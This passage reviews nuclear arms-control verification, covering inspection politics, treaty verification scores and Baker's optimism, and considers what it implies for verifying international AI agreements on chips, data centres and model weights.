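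Delegates at the two governments' 2011 workshop observed that both the host and the inspector have an incentive to see the inspection succeed, because failure would reflect badly on the whole process and might damage the host's international reputation. This could tempt an inspector to explain away a red light.

*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on the six simulations and concludes that secrecy is likely to make complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to achieve. The participants came from the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, 2018), a book from the project, rejects the common view that verification is purely dispassionate and scientific. The evidence is qualitative and comes from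 simulations, so it can suggest what influences inspectors but cannot establish how many unexplained failures a government should tolerate.

### How much is enough?

According to Mayhew and colleagues, a treaty's verification has to give an acceptable chance of detecting a significant violation. Each state decides what "acceptable" and "significant" mean, and the parties then negotiate a shared standard. That standard should change as arsenals shrink. A violation involving 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters less than one involving 10 percent of 100, and if every state has disarmed, even one or two hidden warheads could be decisive. An agreement to delete a model would be in a similar position from the start, because a single hidden copy would defeat it.

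Daley illustrates the politics with the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific calculation. The two sides did not reach agreement, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

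Opponents of a test ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces such a test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard the deception would be. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will serve mainly to block an agreement.

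Daley argues mainly that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and its domestic critics demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis tools can detect more violations in the same data, but they can also extract more secrets.

Daley proposes a way to slow this cycle, though not to stop it. The parties would test ways of cheating against assumptions agreed in advance, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Joint tests would begin before negotiating positions hardened. Scientists did something similar for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds.

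Past treaties suggest that the cycle is not inevitable. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of inspection methods, how deep inspectors could go and whether inspections were automatic.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | Its 2010 successor | 56.8 |
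| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but the biological weapons treaty has one of the lower scores even though these weapons are extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. At the other extreme, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

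The scores depend on weightings that the team chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how well it works. The INF Treaty, for example, ranked third but still collapsed. For AI, Wan and colleagues consider reporting rules and inspection triggers more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. Confirming the custody or deletion of model weights would probably require such deep access.

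### How far nuclear experience supports optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the most developed case that verifying AI agreements could be manageable. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. Inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme, and governments then strengthened the rules.

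Baker then compares the main obstacles to AI verification with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies and governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost at most about as much as the inspections that states already accept for civil nuclear material. A lack of legal precedent need not prevent verification either, because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

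The conclusion depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check computing hardware without exposing what it processes. It also depends on governments setting up a limited system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly if they later wanted stricter checks.

On the first condition, Baker assumes that cutting-edge chips would contain built-in verification mechanisms, but Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust such chips. Daley argues that a state expecting a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept limits than the parties to some nuclear treaties, which accepted that they could not escape each other's weapons. The record of success that Baker describes is also weak evidence about what happens after detection. The INF Treaty had one of the verification systems that Baker ranks among the strongest, yet its commission could not settle the final dispute.

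Baker's case concerns training AI models on thousands of specialised chips, not finding or guarding weight files. Chips are physical objects that a few factories make and inspectors can count, so they are more like the missiles and nuclear material in Baker's examples than weights are. The nuclear successes also did not include recognising warheads directly.

The case could still help with weights indirectly. If governments had already agreed to let inspectors into data centres to check chips, the inspectors could use the same access to install recorders, compare hashes or watch an erasure. They would still face Daley's timing problem: if an inspection uncovered a forbidden model after someone had copied it, the other side would learn about the model too late to prevent the loss.
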